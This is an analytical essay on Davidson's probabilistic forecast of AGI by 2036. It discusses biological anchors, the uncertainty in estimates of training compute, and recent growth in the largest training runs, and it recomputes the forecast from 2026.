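Davidson's other way to set β is to estimate how much computation it took to produce human intelligence in nature, and to use that as a guess at the median for AGI. This method doesn't use calendar years or X. Forecasters call such estimates of nature's computation biological anchors. They start from an estimate by his colleague Joe Carlsmith that matching the human brain takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

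Davidson uses three hypotheses:

- **Lifetime learning.** A person's brain takes about 10²⁴ FLOP to reach the age of 30, since 30 years contain about 10⁹ seconds. AGI has an even chance of arriving by the time a training run uses that much.
- **Evolution.** AGI has an even chance of arriving by 10⁴¹ FLOP, Cotra's estimate for animal evolution.
- **Brain debugging.** The first AGI will need at least as much computation as a brain, and its developers will have to run it for two weeks or more to find the faults. Two weeks contain about 10⁶ seconds, so AGI is impossible below 10²¹ FLOP.

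He combines them into two forecasts. For the lifetime anchor, he counts trials from $1 of compute in 1956, and the median is 10²⁴ FLOP. For the evolution anchor, he counts from 10²¹ FLOP, and the median is 10⁴¹ FLOP. The evolution median is 20 orders of magnitude above its starting point, or 4,628 increases of 1%, so β is 4,628. GPT-3 used 300 times the starting compute, so n is 573. The evolution anchor therefore gives the cautious forecast of 772/(4,628 + 573 + 772), or 13%.

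He doesn't combine the lifetime hypothesis with the late start. The two figures are only three orders of magnitude apart, and the combination would give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within that narrow range of compute. The probability of AGI by 2036 would then be 30% to 50%, which he considers far too confident for such speculative premises.

### A forecast for people with an upper limit

Someone who thinks AGI is very likely by 10⁴¹ FLOP, rather than 50% likely, needs a different distribution. The formula above has a long tail, so it can give a high probability of success by a distant point only if it makes success very likely early on. In Davidson's example, a forecaster is sure that AGI takes more than 10²⁰ FLOP and 90% sure that it takes less than 10⁴⁰. If each order of magnitude is one trial, the formula then gives a chance of over 50% by 10²³ FLOP and over 75% by 10²⁹, which is higher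 than most people with those two beliefs would want to say.

A log-uniform distribution avoids the problem by giving each order of magnitude the same probability. Davidson spreads 80% evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude from 10²¹ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is 4% each, and keeps 20% for larger amounts. By his count, training runs up to GPT-3 had ruled out about 2.7 orders of magnitude. Moving their probability to the remaining amounts raises each remaining order of magnitude to about 4.5%. By 2036, the cautious spending covers 3.3 more, which gives a 15% probability of AGI, and the aggressive spending covers 6.3 more, which gives about 28%.

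As on the dark staircase, each failure makes the next step more likely to succeed. The results can differ a good deal from those of a beta distribution even if the medians agree:

| Forecast | Count starts at | Median before any failures | $100 million | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with research, X = 5 | $1 in 1956 | about 10³³ FLOP | 7% | 12% |
| Lifetime anchor | $1 in 1956 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 8.9% | 16% |
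| Evolution anchor | 10²¹ FLOP | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform | 10²¹ FLOP | about 10³³ FLOP | 15% | 29% |

The comparison with research and the log-uniform distribution start from nearly the same median, but one gives twice the probability of AGI that the other does. AGI takes 17 orders of magnitude more compute under the evolution anchor than under the lifetime anchor, yet the evolution anchor gives a higher probability of AGI by 2036.

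### Why a late start raises the answer

This is because the two anchors include different numbers of failures. The lifetime anchor gave AGI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2020, and when it didn't arrive, the estimated chance per trial fell by half. Under the evolution anchor, few failures had counted by then, because training runs below 10²¹ FLOP are assumed to have had no chance of producing AGI and so provide no evidence.

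If we keep the evolution anchor's median at 10⁴¹ FLOP but count from 1956, β is 8,142, n is 4,087, and the two forecasts are 5.9% and 10.7%. Starting at 10²¹ FLOP instead more than doubles both forecasts.

The forecasts therefore depend heavily on the brain debugging hypothesis. If it is wrong, and a clever enough program could have reached AGI on less computation than a brain uses, then the decades of failure before 10²¹ FLOP count as evidence and the lower figures are right. Davidson finds the hypothesis plausible if compute is an important driver of progress. That seems fair, since someone who thinks compute matters most has little reason to infer much from the failures of machines that had almost none. He weights the four forecasts in the table equally, which puts half the weight on a late start, and arrives at 15% for compute trials.

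### From three units to 8%

Davidson combines the forecasts from calendar years, researcher-years and compute by giving each an initial weight, then reducing the weight of any that had made AGI by 2020 seem likely.

He uses a small example to show why the weights have to change. A button either has a 50% chance of making a sound each time it is pressed or never makes one, and Alex thinks these are equally likely. If Alex never revises that opinion, he gives every press a 25% chance of a sound. That implies a 58% chance of at least one sound in three presses, although Alex is only 50% sure that the button can make a sound at all.

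In his central estimate Davidson assumes that the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2036, which adds about 1,004 compute trials. He drops the log-uniform distribution and divides compute's 30% among the other three forecasts. His inputs give these results when put through the formula:

| Forecast | Initial weight | Chance of no AGI by 2020 | Weight after 2020 | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
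| Calendar years | 30% | 82% | 33% | 4.2% |
| Researcher-years | 30% | 65% | 26% | 8.0% |
| Compute, comparison with research | 5% | 61% | 4% | 8.8% |
| Compute, lifetime anchor | 10% | 51% | 7% | 11% |
| Compute, evolution anchor | 15% | 89% | 18% | 16% |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 100% | 13% | 0% |

Each new weight is the initial weight times the chance of no AGI by 2020, divided by the total of these products for all six rows. The average with the new weights is 7.4%. Davidson gives 7.3% in one place and 7.5% in another, and calls it 8%. Revising the weights has almost no effect here, as the initial weights would have given 7.6%.

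Compute starts with 30% of the weight but supplies a little over half of the final probability. The evolution anchor alone supplies nearly two fifths. Davidson says he set the weights by intuition, and the result depends on that intuition more than readers might expect from such a long calculation.

### Objections to the method

AI research is not a series of identical trials. Davidson answers this objection at greater length than any other, including in his response to a review by the academics Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. One version of the objection is that some steps must happen in sequence. His broader reply is that the trials produce a distribution over total compute, and he doubts that any other reasonable distribution with the same assumptions about difficulty, past failure and future growth would change the answer by more than a factor of two.

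Davidson has good evidence for his argument when the trials are calendar years. With a first-year chance of 1/300, his method gives a 4.2% probability of AGI by 2036, and a version in which failure never lowers the estimate gives 5.2%. The gap is wider for compute, because many more trials have failed. If the chance stayed at 1 in 6,326, the cautious forecast would be 11.5%, compared with 6.9% under his method. These two forecasts are within a factor of two of each other, but the log-uniform distribution gives a result slightly outside that range. Davidson concedes that his argument is "not water-tight" and lists about a dozen distributions that he did not examine, including the log-normal.

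It also seems odd to base a forecast on the chance that the "first trial" would produce AGI, since nothing special happened when somebody first spent $1.01 on computation. The formula partly answers this objection because β and n appear in it only as a sum. A forecaster who starts with a chance of 1/10 and sees ten failures is in the same position as one who starts with 1/20 and has seen none. As long as the total is sensible, it doesn't matter how many of the failures are assumed and how many are observed.

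The total β + n deserves more scrutiny than the first trial. In the central compute case it is 10,412 trials, or 45 orders of magnitude. With one virtual success, this is also the median distance still to go. The forecast therefore gives AGI an even chance of needing more than about 10⁶⁸ FLOP, which is 27 orders of magnitude beyond the estimate for evolution. Hardly anyone believes this, and the probabilities fail Davidson's own test of reasonableness for anyone who takes evolution as a guide to how hard AGI is to develop. Putting so much probability on such distant amounts leaves less for nearer ones, which makes the forecast for 2036 too low. The evolution anchor has a milder form of the same problem, with a median of 10⁴⁶ FLOP after the failures up to GPT-3.

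Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for his warnings about AI, argued against biological anchors in 2021. His main objection was that AI systems use computation very differently from brains or evolution, so the amount nature needed is a poor guide to how much engineers will need. Davidson would grant part of this. He calls the hypotheses highly speculative and says he doesn't literally believe any of them, but he included them because they gave results broadly similar to his other method. That agreement is weak support, because he had so much freedom to choose the inputs to both. But the objection has a limited effect on his overall estimate, which would fall from 7.4% to 5.8% if all of compute's weight went to the comparison with research.

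Another objection is that the formula would give a respectable probability to anything people have tried and failed to do, such as finding the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that the inputs would be different. No serious field is looking for the stone, so the starting chance is much lower. The search is centuries old, so more failures count against it, and the probability that it is impossible is far higher. This is a good answer, but it relies on judgements that the formula doesn't supply. The formula only keeps a forecaster's judgements consistent with each other and with the record of failure.

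One academic reviewer objected to aiming for a single probability, because averaging several forecasts hides how little confidence anyone should have in the result, and this can affect decisions. Suppose that, of five equally credible forecasts, four put AGI far away and one puts it near. Investing in safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Investing is worth 3/5 on average, so someone who relied on the average would not invest. But someone who wanted to limit their worst regret would invest, because they could end up at most 1 worse off than if they hadn't, whereas not investing could leave them 2 worse off. Davidson accepted that merging the forecasts is a choice and suits only people who maximise expected value. He had wanted to begin with the simplest version of the analysis. The reviewer also doubted that any list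 of factors could be complete, and gave the example of a government hostile to AI research, which would change the chance of success from one trial to the next.

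## What counts as the largest training run, and can a 1% increase be measured?

Davidson calculated his 4,087 failed trials from GPT-3's cost and the fall in the price of compute since 1956. He did not have to measure a training run, and the estimate of 3 × 10²³ FLOP cancels out of his central case. Counting the trials since GPT-3, however, requires estimating the compute of actual runs. Developers often publish too little for an exact figure, and it isn't always clear which operations belong to a run.

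### Two ways to estimate a run

One method counts the operations inside the network. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again, which brings the total to the six that Kaplan and colleagues used:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute with a database of over 3,700 AI models, gives the same figure. For mixtures of experts, which are networks that use only some of their parameters for each token, the rule counts only the parameters in use.

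The other method works from the hardware:

compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. In large runs it is usually 30% to 50%, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind the database, works through the example of ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020. OpenAI reported that a version called iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days of work by one V100, an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so at 30% utilisation the run used:

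2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The 30% is Epoch AI's assumption. At 50% the answer would be 1.35 × 10²² FLOP, which is 51 compute trials more.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, since that avoids guessing the utilisation. But two careful counts can give different results. For the 2017 translation model that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, Epoch AI adds up the operations layer by layer and gets 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The six-operations rule, applied to the model's 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion training tokens, gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸. The gap is about 32 trials, or successive 1% increases, even though the developers published the model's size, design and length of training.

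The measured size of a training run also depends on counting conventions. Some sources count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, whereas Epoch AI counts two, a difference of 70 trials. Epoch AI also doesn't adjust for the precision of the numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers. A developer who switched to 8-bit arithmetic could therefore add up to 70 trials with the same chips in the same time.

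### How large is the error?

If a developer discloses neither the size of the model nor the hardware, Epoch AI can still estimate training compute from the model's scores on standard tests (benchmarks). It fits a curve to the scores of models with known compute, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the new model's scores. Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute that it had left out of the fit, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

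These estimates also can't be used to test Davidson's premise. Their compute figures are inferred from performance, so they can't be evidence that compute produces performance. Epoch AI advises leaving them out of any such analysis.

Epoch AI labels the entries in its database by how uncertain they are, and each label stands for a 90% confidence interval. The European Union has its own tolerance, because its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, developers' estimates must be accurate to within 30%. In trials, the errors are:

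| Estimate | Possible error | Compute trials |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, "confident" | factor of 3 either way | 110 |
| Epoch AI, "likely" | factor of 10 either way | 231 |
| Epoch AI, "speculative" | factor of 31 either way | 345 |
| Epoch AI, from benchmarks | factor of 2.2 on average | 79 |
| EU tolerance | 30% too low | 36 |

A year in which the record doubles adds 70 trials, which is less than the possible error in a single "confident" estimate.

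GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, shows how uncertain these estimates can be for a leading model. The benchmark method puts its training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumes that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. With 16-bit arithmetic and 30% to 50% utilisation, that gives a range of 9 × 10²⁵ to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The range spans about 200 successive 1% increases, and the benchmark estimate falls below it. Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in the same month, used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. That is within the range for GPT-4.5, so these figures aren't precise enough to show which run was larger, let alone by what percentage.

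Estimates for newer models are at least as imprecise. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a figure of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a model that is "probably" Anthropic's Mythos 5 and "possibly" OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Regulation has not solved the problem either. According to another post, *FLOP around and find out*, the legal thresholds in Europe and California rely entirely on developers' own reports.

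So nobody will ever observe a single compute trial. This barely affects Davidson's forecast, which depends only on the logarithm of the growth in compute and covers many orders of magnitude. If GPT-3 had really used twice as much compute as he thought, the cautious forecast from his evolution anchor would fall from 12.9% to 12.8%. It is a problem for anyone who uses the unit to track progress from year to year. A claim that the field went through 160 trials last year, say, could easily be wrong by 100. It is safer to treat trials as steps on a logarithmic scale and to report the count in hundreds.

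### Which operations belong to a run?

Davidson counts the compute "used to develop an AI system", which could cover a lot. Epoch AI's database counts pretraining, including the training of any older base model that the new one builds on, and records fine-tuning (further training for particular purposes) in a separate column. The EU's definition is broader. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, developers must include all compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

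Reinforcement learning after pretraining used to take so little compute that it hardly mattered whether it was counted. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* puts pretraining at 90% to 99% of training compute at the time the EU drafted its AI Act. Leaving out the later stages misses one trial (a 1% increase) if they take a hundredth as much compute as pretraining, and about 70 trials if they take as much as pretraining.

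Compute for the later stages is also harder to estimate from hardware, because much of reinforcement learning consists of running the model to produce attempts, which uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 5% to 20% utilisation for reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% for pretraining.

Synthetic data is training material that another model has generated. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on it takes six. If a model the same size as the new one generates all the training data, and the new model trains on it once, counting generation adds a third to the run's compute. For a record-setting run, that adds 29 trials. If the generating model has ten times as many parameters, the total is more than four times the training compute alone, which adds 147 trials. One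 could also count the compute used to train the generating model.

In distillation, developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the EU counts the larger model's compute toward the smaller model's total. Suppose the larger model holds the record and the smaller one takes 5% as much compute to train. Under the EU's rule, the smaller model would set a new record and add five trials, even if it were worse than the model it imitates. Regulators have good reason to count this way, since otherwise a developer could stay under the threshold by distilling, but forecasters don't, because nobody has tried anything at a larger scale.

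Distillation also happens between companies. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's Claude models. If MiniMax trained on them, some of the compute behind its models was Anthropic's, but there is no accounting rule for determining how much.

A new version of an old model raises a similar question. OpenAI's o-series models, which work through a problem at length before answering, probably started from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took between 1% and 30% of the compute of the original models. If the original had been the largest training run, a new version would have added between one and 26 trials. The count also depends on whether versions build on each other. Three updates in a row, each using 10% of the original compute, add 26 trials. Three separate updates of the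 same original add only ten, because the second and third match the first in total compute.

Under EU rules, someone who modifies a model takes on its provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Davidson's count has no such threshold, so a modification just below the EU's could add 28 trials.

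Abandoned runs are the hardest case. If a laboratory completes a run at ten times the record, fails to get AGI and scraps the result, the run should count as 231 trials, because Davidson's method updates on failures. A literal reading would give no trials, because the laboratory has not developed a system. A run that crashed halfway because of a software fault is much weaker evidence. Outsiders seldom hear of either kind, so the public count probably misses some attempts.

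A reasonable rule would count all the computation that shaped the final parameters, including training the original base model, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data, but not the earlier training of a separate model that generated the data or served as a teacher. Other rules are defensible, but a forecaster should apply the same one to every year, because switching from pretraining alone to a broader count could look like a hundred 1% increases.

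### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to increase training compute by about 100 times with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. It released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the newsletter Transformer calculated that the old pattern would have required 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining. That would have exceeded Epoch AI's figure for Grok-3 by 78 trials, each a 1% increase. Instead, GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

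Until around September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. Researchers then found ways to use much more reinforcement learning effectively, and tripling the compute for the later stages became at least as useful as tripling it for pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques could match the old performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute, though it calls this a rough figure that depends on the benchmark.

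In its illustration, a developer using the old approach might spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training. With the new techniques, the developer could get the same performance with only $20 million of pretraining, which cuts total spending from $202 million to $22 million. At a constant price of compute, the second model is 223 trials smaller than the first.

This explains how OpenAI could manage with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 to get an even better model. Epoch AI thinks the main obstacle was time. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of testing and specially prepared problems, and both testing and training take longer on a larger model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI therefore scaled up the later training on a smaller model as far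 as it could in the time available. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI isn't sure how much that mattered.

GPT-5 set a new state of the art and outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including programming and search. But it added no trials under Davidson's definition, which, taken literally, implies that GPT-5 had no chance of being AGI.

Davidson could fairly reply that his trials are only a way of spreading probability over total compute, and that one model does not refute a trend. But GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. Epoch AI estimates that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, whereas Grok-3 used about 22 times as much. Because the count is based on the largest run, it rose by 310 trials between GPT-4 and Grok-3. For most of the state-of-the-art models, a count based on the best model would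 have risen by at most about 110 trials from GPT-4.

OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, so comparing them relies on outside estimates. The comparison also depends on what counts as part of a training run. Epoch AI notes that a larger model could plausibly write training data for a smaller one. If that happened with GPT-5, and the larger model's training were counted, GPT-5's total might exceed GPT-4.5's.

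Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. By one estimate, compute for the later stages of training was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that began with a hundredth of the compute used for pretraining would match it after eight months, and further growth would make the whole run larger. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

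### The largest run as a proxy for all research

Davidson used the largest training run as a proxy for the total compute used in AI research, but this proxy probably works poorly for GPT-5. GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, yet Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 when experiments are included.

Using investor documents reported in the press, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on compute for inference. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion paid for the final training of released models, among them GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The spending figures include projections for the last quarter, and Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI had spread some research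 costs over several years.

Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their compute spending when they went public in January 2026:

| Company | Research and development compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

These estimates have wide error bars. Excluding the Hailuo video models, whose training compute is especially uncertain, lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%. The share of spending that goes to final runs also understates their share of FLOP, because chips stand idle more often during experiments. If experiments achieved half the utilisation of final runs, final runs that took 10% of the spending would account for 18% of the FLOP.

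The largest run can still be a good proxy if it uses only a small share of research compute, as long as that share stays constant. It becomes misleading when the share changes, or when the record passes between companies that divide their compute differently. Suppose the record moved from a company that puts 9.6% of its research compute into final runs to one with the same budget that puts in 22.6%. If each company used its whole share for a single run, the record would grow by 86 trials without any increase in research compute.

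Later figures suggest that OpenAI's share did change. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity was equivalent to 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. About half of the 2025 compute went to research and development, a smaller share than in 2024. OpenAI's total spending on cloud computing rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

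These numbers allow a rough estimate of the count Davidson wanted, for OpenAI alone. If capacity grew smoothly between the year-ends, it averaged about 210,000 H100s in 2024 and 900,000 in 2025. Research and development used about three quarters of that capacity in 2024 and half in 2025, or about 160,000 and 450,000 chip-years. If OpenAI used no more research compute in all the years before 2024 than in 2024 itself, its cumulative research compute grew at least 2.4-fold in 2025, or by nearly 90 trials, even though its new flagship had a smaller final training run than the model before it.

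Other companies still raised the record for the field as a whole. But the two measures diverged at the company that probably had the most compute, so the proxy is unreliable over periods as short as a year. It should be more reliable over a decade, since a laboratory can't enlarge its final runs a thousandfold on a fixed budget. Total research compute would also be a fairer measure if better methods come from experiments, though it is even harder for outsiders to estimate.

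### Compute after training

Neither of Davidson's measures includes the compute used to run a finished model. Leaving it out made sense for an ordinary chatbot in 2020, because running the model drew on abilities it had already gained in training. The distinction is less clear-cut for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering and get better results from the extra computation. Epoch AI therefore doesn't estimate the training compute of models such as OpenAI's o1 from their benchmark scores.

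The same model can use very different amounts of compute to answer a question. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹¹ floating-point operations (FLOP) to write one token, so a 500-token answer takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP. An answer with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 10¹⁶, a hundred times as much, and may solve a problem that the shorter answer doesn't, without any additional trials.

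The line between training and other computation is somewhat arbitrary. A broad definition of training includes the computation a model uses to attempt a mathematics problem during reinforcement learning, but no definition includes the computation it uses to attempt the same problem for a customer. If the developer later trains a new model on the answer it gave the customer, that computation arguably becomes part of the new model's development.

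Inference enters Davidson's report only through his definition of AGI, which requires a system to do the work for no more money than a human would cost. A model that could do any job, but needed $1,000 of computation for a task that a person would do for $100, would not qualify. If the price of compute fell to a tenth, the same model would qualify without further training.

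## How many increases have there been since 2020, and how has the forecast held up?

GPT-3 held the record when Davidson wrote, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run since then, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The number of compute trials, or 1% increases in the record, between the two is:

ln(5 × 10²⁶ / 3 × 10²³) / ln(1.01) ≈ 746

None of them produced AGI, so Davidson's method counts all 746 as failures.

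The true number is probably higher. Developers have not disclosed the compute used to train the strongest models of 2026. If the record kept growing at its usual rate after Grok 4, it is now near 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and the count is about 975. The Grok 4 figure is also uncertain, because Epoch AI estimated it from public statements by xAI that "are often vague". An error of a factor of three would change the count by 110. The forecast hardly depends on which of these numbers is right.

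### Faster than the aggressive forecast

In Davidson's cautious forecast, the largest training run reaches 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2036. Grok 4 was only 26 trials (1% increases) short of that level in 2025, eleven years earlier.

A training run has very likely passed it since, though no developer has confirmed this. The LessWrong post on model sizes gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a model that is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. Willison (2026) quotes a May 2026 SpaceX filing saying that Grok 5 was training at Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis. By August the site had the computing power of 1.1 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). At 30% utilisation and 16-bit precision, the whole site could perform 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 23 days. Several companies share the site, so a single run would probably get only part of it, but even a quarter of the site could do the same number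 of operations in about three months.

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which is 162 trials a year. (The 90% confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold, or 139 to 180 trials.) The same page puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year. Dividing one by the other leaves a 1.43-fold annual gain in computation per dollar. Davidson's assumptions split up in the same way:

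| Growth path | Trials a year | From higher spending | From cheaper compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, cautious | 48 | 19 | 29 |
| Davidson, aggressive | 92 | 63 | 29 |
| Trend since 2020 | 162 | 126 | 36 |

He was nearly right about price. Epoch AI separately estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023, or 40 trials a year, which fits his forecast well enough given that the periods differ. He was much further off on spending, which companies raised twice as fast, measured in trials, as even his aggressive path allowed.

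Davidson chose spending levels for 2036 and did not predict the years in between, so a burst of growth followed by a plateau could still end near his aggressive figure of 6.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. But if the record grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach that figure in 2031.

### How long can the growth last?

Training compute has been growing faster than chip supply. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the largest training run grew only as fast as chip supply, there would be 92 trials a year, which is also Davidson's aggressive pace.

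A developer's compute can grow faster than the world's supply for a while if the developer takes a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. But a company that starts with an eighth of the world's compute and doubles its share every year would have all of it after three years. A developer could also put more of its own compute into one run. OpenAI's final training runs used only about a tenth of its research compute in 2024.

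Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs. It thinks growth could slow after 2027, when runs reach their maximum practical length. Without that third, the present trend would fall to 108 increases of 1% each year, or 2.9-fold annual growth. Developers could make up the difference by building clusters faster or spreading a run across several sites.

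Power is a harder constraint. If the largest run grows fivefold each year from Grok 4's level, starting now, it will reach 3.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the end of 2030. Finishing that run in six months at 30% utilisation would take the equivalent of 68 million H100s. Colossus 2 needed 946 megawatts when it had the equivalent of 1.1 million, so at that ratio the run would draw 58 gigawatts, enough for tens of millions of American homes. Newer chips will use less power per operation, so this overstates the need, but the gap between the need and existing capacity is large. Colossus 2 has since grown to 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the most at any known site. Epoch AI reports that Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Gigawatt sites take about two years to build, so the capacity available for training in 2028 should already be visible in construction plans.

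If costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost $150 billion in 2030 and $276 trillion in 2036, more than twice what the world produces in a year. The early part of that growth is more plausible than it sounds. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

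Epoch AI says present trends "appear set to continue through 2030". Bengio and colleagues are more guarded. They consider it plausible that progress by then will slow for lack of data or energy, continue at its current pace, or accelerate because AI speeds up AI research. Fivefold growth looks possible until 2030, though close to the upper limit, but not for another decade.

### The forecast again, from 2026

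These limits suggest three growth paths for the ten years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2036, all starting from Grok 4's level:

- **Slow.** The record grows 1.6-fold a year, Davidson's cautious pace, which gives 483 trials.
- **Middle.** It grows fivefold a year until the end of 2030. Spending then levels off and only chips improve, by 1.49-fold a year.
- **Fast.** It grows fivefold a year throughout, for 1,617 trials. This is a ceiling on the answer and not a serious prediction.

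For the middle path and the forecast that compares compute with research, the calculation runs as follows. Here n is the number of failed trials so far, m the number still to come by 2036, and 6,325 the virtual failures from before:

n = 4,087 + 746 = 4,833

m = (4 × 161.75) + (6 × 40.1) ≈ 887

P = 887 / (6,325 + 4,833 + 887) = 7.4%

Had the record been at 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP already, n would be 5,062 and the answer 7.2%. If the record simply followed chip supply for ten years, m would be 921, close to the middle path. The other compute forecasts need only their own starting values:

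| Chance of AGI by 2036 | As of 2020 | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with research | 7–12% | 4.2% | 7.4% | 13% |
| Lifetime anchor | 9–16% | 5.1% | 8.9% | 15% |
| Evolution anchor | 13–22% | 7.5% | 13% | 21% |
| Log-uniform | 15–29% | 11% | 20% | 36% |
| Average | 15% | 6.9% | 12% | 21% |

Davidson's compute forecast is slightly lower than it was, despite six years of growth well beyond what he assumed, because about half of the probability was in trials that have now failed. If he had known in 2020 how fast the record would grow, his comparison with research would have given 1,633 trials by 2036 on the middle path and a 13.6% chance of AGI. The 746 trials that are over accounted for 6.7 percentage points of that chance.

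Davidson's overall estimate also includes calendar years and researcher-years. Calendar years now give 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6%. Researcher-years give 105/(1,265 + 734 + 105), or 5.0%, if the total has kept growing by 11% a year. With his original weights, updated for the absence of AGI so far, the overall probability of AGI by 2036 is 5.1% on the middle path, 3.9% on the slow one and 7.1% on the fast one. The middle figure is close to the 4.6% he calculated in 2021 assuming no AGI by the end of 2025. Most of the drop since 2020 comes from having fewer years left before 2036. Under the comparison with research, ten years at the cautious pace gave a probability of 4.4% in 2020 and give 4.2% now.

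Under the lifetime anchor, AGI had an even chance of arriving by 10²⁴ FLOP, about what a human brain uses in 30 years. Grok 4 used 500 times that, so a brain's worth of computation has not been enough, at least with the methods people have tried. This barely changes Davidson's version of the forecast, because he counts from one dollar's worth of compute in 1956. The 500-fold overshoot adds only 625 trials to more than 4,200, which raises the probability of AGI by this point from 50% to 53%. Since that leaves a 47% chance of no AGI by now, its absence is only weak evidence against the forecast, but a forecast so close to even was also not very informative.

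### Failure and progress at the same time

Each failed trial lowers the chance assigned to the next one, however good the resulting system is. Based on the comparison with research, the chance for the next trial was 1 in 10,413 in 2020 and is now 1 in 11,159.

The leading AI systems have improved a lot over the past year. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients once paid people to do, and evaluators judge whether the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. If Grok 4 still held the record for the largest training run, there would be no trials in those thirteen months. On the fivefold trend, there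 would be about 175, which would have lowered the chance per trial by 1.5%.

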